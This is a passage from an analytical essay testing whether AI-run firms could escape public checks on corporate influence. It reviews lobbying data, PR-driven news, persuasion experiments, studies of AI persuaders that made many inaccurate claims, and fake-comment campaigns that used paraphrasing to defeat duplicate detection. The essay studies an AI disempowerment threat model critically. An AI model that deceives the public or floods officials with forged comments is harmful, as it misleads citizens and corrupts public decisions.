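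Elections also affect how often the rich win. In a study of US senators described by The Economist, Republicans sided with the rich 86% of the time and Democrats 35% of the time on issues that divide rich and poor voters. Voters can therefore change the result by replacing one party with the other, even if both parties listen to donors more than they should.

### Quiet issues and blocked proposals

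All studies that use Gilens's data probably understate what business can achieve, because they include only issues that pollsters thought worth asking about. Pollsters rarely ask about a tax break for two companies in a national survey. Gilens and Page think an interest group may often get its way on such narrow matters, perhaps without opposition.

Decades earlier, the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider similarly suggested that business groups tend to beat ordinary citizens when few people are involved and the issue gets little public attention. Interest groups regularly give officials self-serving information and draft legislation for them. When a draft covers an obscure technical point, legislators may lack the time and knowledge to rewrite it. Companies have more trouble getting their way on well-known issues because voters have opinions about them and rival groups get involved.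 A company with an unpopular aim therefore has good reason to keep the issue from attracting public attention.

Some proposals also fail because politicians never seriously consider them. This may have happened to some of the many proposals on Gilens and Page's list that were more popular with the public than with interest groups. The data cannot show how many, because they do not distinguish proposals that Congress ignored from those it rejected.

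Interest groups spend much of their effort opposing policy changes. At least one group took a side on 1,357 of the proposals. In 55% of these cases, most of the groups involved opposed the change, and in 36% most favoured it. The American system makes opposition easier because either chamber of Congress or the president can block a proposal. Even among proposals with 80% public support, only about 43% became policy.

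Government inaction is especially useful to a new industry, because there are few rules about a new technology and companies are free to carry on until more are made. The automated firms in Critch's story would often be in this position, and could avoid a good deal of regulation without persuading anyone to pass a law. But companies that need a new law face the same obstacles as everyone else. When interest groups and the affluent both strongly supported a change, it still failed 44% of the time. Business groups clearly have influence, but they do not control Congress if they can fail this often with affluent allies.

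### How much of the premise survives

The evidence does not support the strong version of premise 1, in which the public has no control over what the government does about corporations. That version relies on the finding that average citizens have no influence, and Gilens's data are not good enough to establish this. The weaker version, in which the public has much less control than it should, is more plausible. Business groups affect policy, they outnumber mass-membership groups, and they probably do best on issues that few people follow. Their positions are also slightly opposed to what the average citizen wants.

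Most of this evidence comes from one country and ends in 2002, so corporate influence may well have grown since then. But public opinion and elections still seem to affect policy, so the public has some power left to lose. The objector therefore still needs an argument for premise 3.

These studies also treat people's preferences as given, which may hide some corporate influence. If an industry persuaded the public to support its preferred policy, a government doing what the industry asked would seem to be following public opinion. Gilens and Page acknowledge that their results provide little evidence about this kind of power. The public and business groups still disagree often enough to suggest that companies have not persuaded people on every issue, though they may have on some.

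## How far news and opinion follow corporate public relations

Premise 1 holds for public opinion only if companies get their message in front of people, usually through the news, and the message then changes what people think. Companies often get into the news, but how their message affects readers is much less clear.

### How corporate material reaches readers

The press release is the cheapest way for a company to get its story into the news. The communications scholar Oscar Gandy called such material an "information subsidy", because the company pays for the research and writing and the newspaper gets the story free. The subsidy is worth most to a newsroom with many pages to fill and few reporters. *A Compromised Fourth Estate?* (Lewis, Williams and Franklin, 2008) reports that a release often passes through a news agency, which sells ready-written reports to many newspapers at once.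 An agency reporter may have ten stories to write that day and little time to add anything. A newspaper then prints the agency's version, sometimes under its own reporter's name, and readers cannot tell that the story began in a press office.

Companies also pay for research that gives reporters something to write about. In 2006 Easymoney, an online finance company, commissioned a study to publicise its new mortgages, which claimed that young people were becoming more impatient. Newspapers repeated the claim fairly uncritically. BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme used the same publicity material but also invited a psychologist, who criticised both the findings and the habit of rushing out research for PR. The stakes are higher when a company funds research into the safety of its own product. It can publicise the favourable studies and keep quiet about the rest, which gives readers the wrong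 impression even if every published study is accurate. The DAOs in version 1d of Critch's scenario do much the same with news articles.

A front group is an organisation that companies set up or pay for so that their argument seems to come from someone independent. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, give the example of the Council for Solid Waste Solutions, which promoted plastic recycling in the United States and helped establish the modern recycling system. The plastics industry's trade association, whose members included Exxon, Dow and DuPont, had created the council to draw attention away from the waste their products generate. A reporter who quoted both the council and a plastics company would seem to have two independent sources, although both represented the plastics industry.

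Advertisers mostly affect what a newspaper leaves out. Suppose a local paper gets a fifth of its income from one car dealer, and a reporter hears that the dealer has been charging for repairs it never made. The dealer may not need to threaten anyone, since the editor knows the paper could lose that income if it runs the story. This influence is very hard to measure because researchers who study published articles cannot count the ones that editors dropped.

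### What British newspapers printed in 2006

Lewis and his colleagues at Cardiff University studied how much of the news came from these outside suppliers. They chose outlets where they least expected a problem: the *Guardian*, *The Times*, the *Independent*, the *Daily Telegraph*, the mid-market *Daily Mail*, and radio and television news from the BBC and its competitors. They collected 2,207 newspaper items and 402 broadcast items on domestic news from two weeks in March and April 2006, then searched for the press releases and agency reports behind each one.

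| Where the content came from | Newspapers | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly or mainly PR | 19% | 17% |
| Wholly or mainly news agencies or other media | 49% | 27% |
| Wholly or mainly any of these sources | 60% | 34% |
| No material from these sources that researchers could find | 12% | 18% |

The shares of stories drawn from PR and from news agencies overlap because agencies pass on a lot of PR. Of the stories that seemed to consist entirely of PR, 47% closely followed an agency report. Newspapers credited only 1% of their stories to an agency.

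The 60% figure is weaker support for the objection than it looks, because much of that material is ordinary agency reporting and companies produce only some of the PR. Business supplied 38% of the PR in newspapers, government 21%, public bodies such as hospitals and the police 23%, and charities and campaign groups 11%. If business also accounted for 38% of the stories that relied mainly on PR, about 7% of all newspaper stories came mainly from company press offices. This rough estimate may be too low, because the sample left out the business pages and Lewis and colleagues counted only the PR they could trace. One publicist told them that he now rarely used press releases and preferred to feed selected remarks to journalists he knew. PR played at least some part in 41% of newspaper stories, or 54% including those that looked like PR but that the researchers could not confirm.

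Company PR was also most successful on subjects that have little to do with how companies are controlled. Health stories relied on PR most, with 37% based mainly or wholly on it. The *Daily Mail*, for example, reproduced a drug company's press release about a new hay fever vaccine without adding anything. An article like this may help sell a vaccine, but it does little to stop a government from regulating its maker. Political stories contained the least traceable PR, although political press officers often brief reporters anonymously, which leaves no document to trace.

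The lack of checking is more worrying. In 112 newspaper articles that rested on specific factual claims, journalists had thoroughly corroborated the claims in only 12% and had not corroborated them at all in 70%. A newspaper that picks up a company's press release may well print any false claims in it unchecked.

### Later studies and the arrival of AI

*Subsidizing the news?* found much less copying in the Netherlands. The study searched ten years of Dutch news for traces of 4,455 press releases from companies and non-governmental organisations. About one newspaper article in ten started with a press release, and the share was slightly higher for the news agency. Neither the newspapers nor the agency routinely copied and pasted the text. Different methods probably explain part of the gap between the two countries. The Cardiff team started from the articles and counted PR from any source,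 including government departments and the police, whereas the Dutch study started from the press releases of particular kinds of organisation.

Research on "churnalism", the practice of turning other people's material into news with little or no reporting, has produced mixed findings, according to *Copy, paste, and publish*, a review of 46 papers from 1999 to 2024. Some of the variation may depend on the story. In *Reconsidering churnalism*, Schafraad found that journalists were more likely to do their own reporting on a corporate press release when certain features that make an event newsworthy were prominent in it. A company may therefore be more likely to get its own wording into print when the story is less newsworthy. Similarly, evidence on lobbying suggests that business does best on issues that attract little attention.

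Journalists still depend on PR for ideas. In a survey of nearly 2,000 journalists in 19 markets, Cision (2026) found that 66% relied on press releases, pitches and similar material for leads. Cision sells services to PR departments, so it benefits from a high number, and a journalist who gets an idea from a press release may still investigate it properly. Even so, a single news agency can prompt a lot of coverage. In Latvia, the only national agency prompted 47% of online articles about a reform of the country's administrative regions, according to *Pulling a rabbit out of a hat* (2025). That reform was a government project, but a company can also reach many outlets by getting its version into an agency report.

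The biggest change since 2006 is that software can now write both the press release and the article. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 537,413 corporate press releases published between January 2022 and September 2024. Its statistical method estimates the share of text in a large collection that AI wrote or substantially changed, without judging each document separately. For releases published before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the estimates were 2–3%, which were false positives. By late 2023 the estimates had reached about 24% on the distribution service Newswire and 16% on its counterpart PR Newswire, and they then stayed level.

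AI use may have kept growing after that without showing up in the estimate, because the method has trouble detecting AI text that a person has heavily edited, according to Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI*. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025), a survey of nearly 1,000 communications staff, gives a much higher figure, but it counts anyone who uses AI for the job, however little of the final text the AI wrote. Consumers also use AI in disputes with companies. Liang and colleagues estimate that it helped with about 18% of the text in complaints that Americans sent to the federal consumer finance regulator.

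The best figures for newspapers come from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They used a commercial AI detector to check 186,507 articles published on the websites of 1,528 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. The detector marked 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined share was 1.7% among papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% among smaller ones. Weather stories had some of the highest rates, and stories about crime and war had some of the lowest. The team checked 200 of the marked articles by hand and found a disclosure of AI use in only seven.

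Opinion pages give executives a more direct route to readers, because guest contributors don't have to persuade a reporter to cover the story. At the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the detector found AI use in 4.5% of recent opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles. Contributors whose pieces were flagged included chief executives and US senators.

Neither team traced press releases into articles, so these figures do not show that unchecked corporate claims are now reaching readers through AI. They do suggest that copying will become harder to detect. In 2006, researchers could compare the wording of an article with that of a press release. A reporter can now ask a chatbot to reword the release, and the article will contain the same claims in different sentences. This is most likely to happen at small local papers, which often have very few reporters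 and may be the only outlet covering a dispute between a town and its largest employer.

### Whether the message changes minds

Readers do not necessarily believe what they read. The best experiments on political persuasion come from election campaigns, where, as in corporate PR, professionals spend a lot of money trying to change people's minds.

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 40 field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a real campaign mails, phones or visits a randomly chosen group of voters and leaves another group alone. Researchers compare how the two groups say they will vote, or how their precincts actually vote. When campaigns made contact in the two months before a general election, the average effect was 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote changed for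 every 800 people contacted. The most optimistic reading of the data gives about one in 175.

Earlier contact sometimes seemed to work, but the effect didn't last. In one experiment, television advertising moved support by 5.4 points at first, but researchers could detect no effect later. Campaigns can do better if they find out who is persuadable. Working America, the canvassing organisation behind the nine new experiments, ran trials early in the 2016 campaign and used the results to choose whom to visit. Kalla and Broockman report in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading* (2017) that in one state this gained 5.6 more votes in the presidential race per 100 conversations than the usual way of choosing people. But few campaigns have the money and skill to do this, and it does not work in every election.

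Fewer of these experiments tested television and online advertising. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested it in 59 experiments on 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign, reported in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. Nearly every week, they showed participants one or two new campaign advertisements, or a car insurance advertisement as a comparison. The political advertisements moved opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, the latter too little to distinguish from no effect. Results were similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents, and for attacks and positive messages, so the small averages were not the result of large opposite effects cancelling out.

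In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale University press release republished by Phys.org, Coppock says that even small effects could decide a close election. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) examined experiments that campaigns had run on their own advertisements and found it hard to predict which ones would persuade people. Testing therefore helps, but most of the benefit goes to campaigns that can afford to show the winning advertisement widely. Companies can test their messages too, and a large company has more money than almost any candidate.

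Corporate PR also has an advantage over a presidential campaign. Kalla and Broockman argue that persuasion fails near a general election because voters already know which party they support and have heard the arguments from both sides. When people vote directly on a proposed law, the ballot shows no party label. In these votes, contact from a campaign changed the result by an average of 3.2 points, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 5.0, though about half of the estimates come from a single study of campaign letters. If 52% of voters supported a tax on sugary drinks and the drinks companies reached every voter with a campaign of average effect, support would fall to about 49% and the tax would fail. Supporters of the tax could also send letters if they had enough money to do so.

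Most disputes about companies are more like the drinks tax than a presidential election. Few people have a settled view on packaging standards or pesticide licensing, and the public may hear only from the company.

### Years of publicity and the anti-littering campaign

People who think PR is powerful can reply that these experiments measure the wrong effect over too short a time. PR may strongly influence which issues people think about, even if it does little to change their opinions on those issues. It can also create doubt. People who are unsure whether a product is harmful have little reason to demand a ban, so the manufacturer only has to keep them unsure, as tobacco companies did for many years.

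An experiment lasting a few weeks would miss much of this. It compares people who received an extra message with people who did not, but both groups may have heard from the same industry all their lives. Kalla and Broockman say their results do not cover a campaign's influence on how the media tell the story.

Such an experiment might miss a case like Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering organisation. Park and Tegmark describe how the packaging industry and its associates, including Coca-Cola and the Dixie Cup Company, created it. Its best-known advertisement shows a Native American man shedding a tear over a littered landscape. One of its slogans was "People start pollution. People can stop it." The message is hard to disagree with, but it holds the person who drops a cup responsible for waste and leaves out the company that decided to sell drinks in disposable cups.

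The campaign did not have to persuade anyone that packaging waste was good. According to Park and Tegmark, it divided people who disliked waste into those who wanted to pick up litter now and those who wanted companies to produce less packaging. They use a mathematical model to show why such a division helps an industry. Each side has a certain total strength, which it divides equally among its parts, and the two sides fight a series of battles, one part against another. The chance of winning a battle depends on the relative strength of the two parts involved. Suppose a united industry is three times as strong as its opponents:

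- If the opponents are also united, a single battle decides the matter, and they win it with a probability of 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.
- If they split into two equal halves, each half is only a sixth as strong as the industry and wins a battle with a probability of 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%. The industry now has to get past both halves, which helps the opponents a little, but their overall chance of winning still falls to about 16%.

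The model shows that a company can gain from dividing its opponents, but not that Keep America Beautiful divided them. Park and Tegmark assert this effect without measuring it. Environmentalists might have disagreed about priorities anyway, and people do drop litter. Measuring the effect would require knowing what Americans would have demanded from packaging companies without the campaign. An experiment that showed the advertisement to half of a sample would probably find that it made people dislike litter more, but it would not reveal whether the campaign had kept anyone from proposing a packaging law.

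The reply is therefore plausible, but researchers have almost no way to test it. The experiments give some reason to doubt it, because effects that fade within weeks cannot build up over decades unless the company keeps paying to renew them. A rich industry can afford to do that, especially if nobody is paying for the opposite message. Long campaigns probably affect which solutions people consider, but nobody knows by how much, and a probable influence of unknown size is not enough to establish premise 1.

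### What the public still controls

People keep most control over opinions they already hold firmly. A company that wants to defeat a candidate cannot count on advertising to change many votes near a general election, however much it spends. People have less control over which subjects come up and how they first hear about them. On an unfamiliar subject, a press release may be the only source a journalist has time to read.

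Journalists also quote people outside business. The Cardiff researchers found that newspapers and broadcasters quoted business people in 17% of stories, more often than campaign groups (13%) but less often than politicians (28%). Trade unionists, who are among the people most likely to oppose a company, appeared in only 1.5%.

One story from the Cardiff sample shows how a company's critics can still reach the public. In March 2006 the Food Standards Agency, the British food regulator, backed down over recommended salt levels after pressure from food industry lobbyists. The main news agency reported the new guidelines without much comment. The *Daily Mail* took most of its basic information from the news agency, but added contrary research and criticism from health campaigners and ran the story on its front page. The industry had swayed the regulator but could not stop a national newspaper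 from informing its readers, who could still vote the government out.

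## What greater scale would add

The cost and scarcity of skilled workers limit how much influence a company can buy. It has to hire canvassers to talk to voters one at a time and lobbyists to talk to officials. An automated firm would give this work to AI systems and could do much more of it for the same money.

Greater scale would matter mostly for campaigns aimed at large numbers of people. No company today can afford a personal conversation with every US voter, but a big company can already afford to send a lobbyist to each of the 535 members of Congress. Lobbyists are also paid partly for knowing officials, and a company cannot get more of that by buying more computing power.

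### What a conversation costs

Suppose a company wants one conversation with each of 150 million people, roughly the number who voted in the 2024 US presidential election. AI developers charge by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long on average, and they usually charge less for the text a model reads (input) than for the text it writes (output). The example rests on three assumptions:

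- Each conversation uses 30,000 input tokens at $2 per million. The input is large because the model rereads its instructions and the whole conversation before every reply.
- Each conversation uses 5,000 output tokens at $10 per million.
- A human canvasser needs $10 of paid time to hold the same conversation.

Each conversation would cost $0.11, with $0.06 for input and $0.05 for output, so 150 million conversations would cost $16.5 million. Human canvassers would cost $1.5 billion, about 90 times as much.

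The $10 figure is a reasonable guess. In recent experiments on persuasion, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers paid champion debaters £30 an hour and professional canvassers £140 an hour, so a conversation of that length cost £7 with a debater and about £33 with a canvasser. These figures leave out some costs on both sides, such as training the canvassers and finding out how to contact 150 million people.

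Human canvassers are also limited in number. At 14 minutes each, the conversations would take 35 million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 17,500 people. To finish in the month before a vote, the company would need around 210,000 canvassers.

### Fabricated support in 2017

A company can also use scale to make its position look popular, and people did this before language models could write a convincing letter. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The commission received more than 22 million comments. After an investigation, the New York Attorney General concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to *New York Attorney General* (Arbel,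 2021), an Associated Press report.

Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments to the FCC, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The coalition had hired six marketing companies to recruit real supporters with prizes such as gift cards. Instead, comments were submitted under the names of real people who had not agreed to them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, and reached agreements with three of the marketing companies. Three of the six marketing companies had also worked on more than 100 unrelated campaigns. Those campaigns produced another million fake comments and more than 3.5 million fake signatures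 on letters and petitions, according to Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*.

The industry paid about 49 cents for each fake comment. A 19-year-old student on the other side of the dispute, working alone, filed 7.7 million comments. So cost had stopped limiting the number of fake comments well before AI could write them.

AI does make it easier to vary the comments. If a thousand letters share the same wording, software can group them and an official can treat them as one. But *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that give feedback on proposed US regulations, reports that campaigns increasingly paraphrase their letters, shuffle the sentences or have a language model rewrite them, and that these changes defeat a standard method of finding near-duplicates. There is still no reliable way to detect AI rewrites.

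### AI-written letters and recent campaigns

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether politicians treat AI-written letters differently from human ones. They sent about 32,000 emails on six issues, including guns, taxes and health care, to more than 7,000 state legislators. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails and GPT-3, then OpenAI's best language model, wrote the rest, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. The researchers had first trained the model on left-wing and right-wing letters written by the students.

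Legislators answered AI-written and human-written emails at nearly the same rate. The overall gap was about two percentage points, and there was no difference on three of the six issues, according to Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. A few legislators became suspicious, including one who asked why a single father was called Rebecca, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*.

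A reply is weak evidence of influence, since a legislator can answer a letter politely and then vote the other way. Susan Lerner of Common Cause New York, a group that campaigns for open government, told Gothamist that email matters less than it used to because legislators spend more time reaching people on social media. But the experiment does show that a model much weaker than today's could pass for a constituent.

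The best-documented recent campaign opposed rules that Southern California's air quality board voted on in June 2025. The rules would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage the sale of electric ones. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but this one attracted more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). The consultant who ran the campaign is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, which opposed the rules. He would not say who had paid for the work. The board rejected the rules seven to five.

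AI may not have written the comments, despite the newspaper's headline. CiviClick's chief executive later said it had not, although the company uses AI to write letters in other campaigns. No one knows how many comments were forged. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders and five replied. Two confirmed their letters, and three said they knew nothing about them.

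The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the comments almost certainly influenced the board, and the consultant claimed they had made "a massive difference", though he has an interest in advertising his success. But Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* notes that a US Attorney had threatened to sue the board over any penalties on gas appliances. About 250 people also joined the meeting, and many of the opponents among them worried about the cost. The margin was two votes, so any of these might have decided the result.

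Similar complaints have arisen elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them. CiviClick had worked on that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten residents denied sending emails in their names against clean air rules. According to the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), a group linked to the oil industry had used Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. In all these cases, the worst conduct was using people's names without permission, as the marketing companies had done in 2017.

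### Whether AI persuades better

Cheap conversations with AI would matter little if they didn't change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, 2025), is the largest test so far of whether they do. In three experiments, almost 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

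GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence helped more than telling it to use stories or appeal to people's values. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, never added more than one point. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. But about 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

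This left open whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with four groups of people on ten British policy issues. Participants chatted by text without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid preparation.

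| Human persuaders | Pay per hour | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters then spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said in their own past conversations. They improved slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how many claims it can fit into a conversation. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell which persuaders were making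 inaccurate claims.

AI also persuaded people to give money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

But most of the change in opinion faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared.

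A company could partly make up for this by repeating the conversations, because each one costs so little. On the assumptions above, holding one conversation a month with each of 150 million people for a year would cost $198 million, about an eighth of the price of a single round by human canvassers. But nobody has shown that repeated conversations sustain the effect, and people may get bored or irritated long before the twelfth.

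### Attention and diminishing returns

The cost example includes the persuader's time but not the listener's. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour. If a company paid 150 million people at that rate for 14 minutes each, it would spend £420 million on their attention, many times its computing bill. At $1.30 to the pound, replacing the canvassers with AI would then cut the total cost by about 73%, from $2.05 billion to $0.56 billion, compared with 99% if listeners were not paid.

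Most companies would not pay people to listen, so fewer people would listen. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people to get its 20,000 messages, a success rate of about 4%, and signing a letter takes much less effort than arguing for 15 minutes. People who agree to talk about packaging law with a chatbot may also be unusual. The experiments therefore show how persuasive AI is once it has someone's attention, but give little evidence of how often a company could get that attention.

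Companies that run popular chatbots would not need to find an audience, because hundreds of millions of people already talk to these systems every week, sometimes about politics. Such a company could decide which positions its chatbot argues for, and the effect might be large even if each conversation changed people's opinions only slightly.

More information per conversation also brings diminishing returns. The slowed-down AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation and moved opinion by roughly 10 points. At full speed, it made about 37 and moved opinion by roughly 14. If the number of claims explains the difference, the first dozen moved opinion more than twice as far as the next 25. Bigger models help only modestly. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add 1.6 points.

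### What happens to a flooded channel

Officials can respond to mass campaigns by giving less weight to the number of comments. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to read public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that US rulemaking law does not require agencies to consider how many they receive. Agencies are supposed to look at the substance of each distinct argument, so a million copies of one letter should count for little. They already have plenty of experience with large volumes of comments. The main federal website published about 46,000 comments on proposed rules a year between 2000 and 2007, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025.

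Journalists are easier to mislead with a large number. Until September 2026, anyone filing a comment with an attachment on Regulations.gov could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public comment count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The trick required no AI and cost nothing, and the agency that runs the website ended it by removing a question from a form.

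Discounting the number of letters stops officials from mistaking a paid campaign for public opinion, but it can hurt the public more than the company behind the campaign. Suppose a regulator receives 300 genuine letters asking for cleaner air and 20,000 doubtful ones asking for the opposite. If it ignores them all, the campaign can still help the company even though nobody believed it, because the 300 residents may have lost their only way of reaching the regulator, while the company still has a lobbyist.

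A company could also avoid the discount by sending better comments. If AI can produce a hundred separate technical objections to a rule, an agency that judges comments by their substance has to read them all. This tactic is probably most useful on obscure rules, where business already does well and few others comment. Hiring experts to contest every minor rule would be expensive, but AI could make such challenges routine.

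### When both sides have the tools

Citizens' groups can use AI too, and cheap persuasion may be worth more to them because they have less money. On the assumptions above, a residents' association would pay $200,000 for human canvassers to talk to all 20,000 people in a town, but $2,200 for AI to do it. AI also reduces the effort of taking part, so someone who would not give up an evening to oppose a tariff might spend two minutes on a letter.

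If everyone's costs fall by the same proportion, a company with 100 times the budget can still buy 100 times as many conversations. But there are only so many people to talk to, so once both sides can afford to reach everyone in town, the company gains little from the rest of its budget. Limited attention makes mass persuasion harder for everyone, but it also helps the poorer side catch up.

The 2017 comments are a less encouraging example. They show that equal tools do not give the public more influence if both sides use them to impersonate the public. The student's 7.7 million fake comments nearly matched the industry's 8.5 million, at almost no cost. This did not help the people who had written real comments, because those comments made up less than a fifth of the total and officials had to find them among the forgeries.

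Access to the tools may not stay equal either. In the 2025 experiments, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, a larger gap than the researchers expected from a 100-fold increase in the computing power used for training. A company that kept such a training method to itself would have an advantage. But Hackenburg and colleagues made a small, freely downloadable model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by training a second model to choose its best replies. A group with some technical skill could do the same. Groups that depend on a commercial model are more vulnerable, since its supplier can refuse to let it argue their case.

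### Whether scale alone passes the tests

AI could remove most of the cost of hiring people to hold persuasive conversations. But these conversations also take the listener's time, which AI does not replace. Listeners' attention therefore still limits how much persuasion can happen, so greater scale does not clearly remove a check. The case is even weaker for fake comments, which already cost almost nothing before AI could write them.

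Existing remedies also still apply. The Attorney General traced the 2017 comments to the people behind them, and the Southern Californian agency is considering a secure website for comments. Some remedies will need updating. California's 2019 law on bots requires automated accounts to identify themselves when they try to influence people politically or commercially, but labelling messages as AI-generated has not so far made them less persuasive. Courts and elections can still constrain a company even if it can use AI to converse with the public cheaply.

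Scale also does not prevent people from reversing the result. Most of the measured change in opinion disappears on its own within months. The Southern Californian board sent its rejected rules back to a committee and can vote on them again.

Scale alone therefore fails all three tests, though it could still considerably reduce the public's influence. It comes closest to passing when a firm also runs the chatbot that people consult every day. Neither the cost of persuasion nor the difficulty of getting attention would limit such a firm much. People could still avoid its persuasion by switching to a rival's chatbot, unless the rival was promoting the same view.

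## What greater speed would add

Most corporate campaigns last long enough for someone to answer them. If a quarry company claims in March that a new site will create 300 jobs, the local paper can check the figure in April, and the council can consider both when it votes in June. Time to react is therefore a check on corporate influence. An automated firm could weaken this check by doing any of three things faster:

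- producing messages
- adjusting those messages to the way people respond
- creating facts that lawmakers then have to accept, such as a service that a million voters already use

Producing messages faster adds the least, because companies can already do it very quickly. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016) examines companies whose business plans depend on changing the law. In one example, the ride-hailing company Uber used its app to ask customers to petition the governor of Illinois to veto a bill that would have restricted it, and 25,000 people signed within an hour. AI could hardly have improved on that, and officials wouldn't read messages any faster if AI wrote them.

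### How long public decisions take

Before a US federal agency can issue most rules, it has to publish a proposal, invite comments and explain its final decision. The comment period usually lasts a month or two, but the whole process takes much longer. In 2009 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the 16 rules it had examined took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14.

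Many rules take less time. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that the median rule took 13 months, although the Occupational Safety and Health Administration averaged a decade for the four rules it completed in the period studied. Four years is therefore a reasonable figure for a large, contested rule, but not for a routine one. Elections come at similar intervals. Americans elect a president every four years and the House of Representatives every two, and a British government can go five years without a general election.

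### What the extra rounds buy

A company campaigning against a rule that takes four years to make could revise its message about 200 times at one revision a week, or about 35,000 times at one an hour.

The company learns from a round only if it can measure how people responded. Suppose it shows two versions of a message to two groups and wants to detect a difference of one percentage point in support. If opinion is evenly divided, the usual statistical standards require about 39,000 people in each group, or 78,000 per round. Weekly rounds would need about 16 million responses over the four years. Hourly rounds would need about 2.7 billion, or eight from every person in the United States. Larger differences are easier to detect, but political advertisements typically move voting intentions by less than a point in total, so the differences between them are likely to be small.

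Running more rounds of testing would bring diminishing returns even if testing were free and perfectly accurate. If the company tries a new message in each round and the persuasiveness of its messages follows a bell curve, the best of 200 messages will on average be about 2.7 standard deviations better than a typical one, and the best of 35,000 a little over 4. Running 175 times as many rounds would therefore increase the best message's lead over a typical one by only about 50%.

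The regulator also decides only once. The company can run thousands of tests of what persuades the public, but officials make the decision, and the company gets only occasional hints, from meetings and published drafts, of what persuades them.

Faster adjustment would be more useful just before a vote, when slower opponents have no time left to answer. It would also make a campaign harder to rebut, because a company may have moved on to another claim by the time a reporter has spent three days disproving the first and published the article. Kulveit and colleagues worry more broadly that AI could produce new harmful ideas faster than people learn to recognise them, since societies build up resistance slowly, through experience. Nobody has measured whether this is happening. But a company that keeps changing its story gives reporters a reason to distrust whatever it says next, even without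 checking each claim.

### Growing too big to ban

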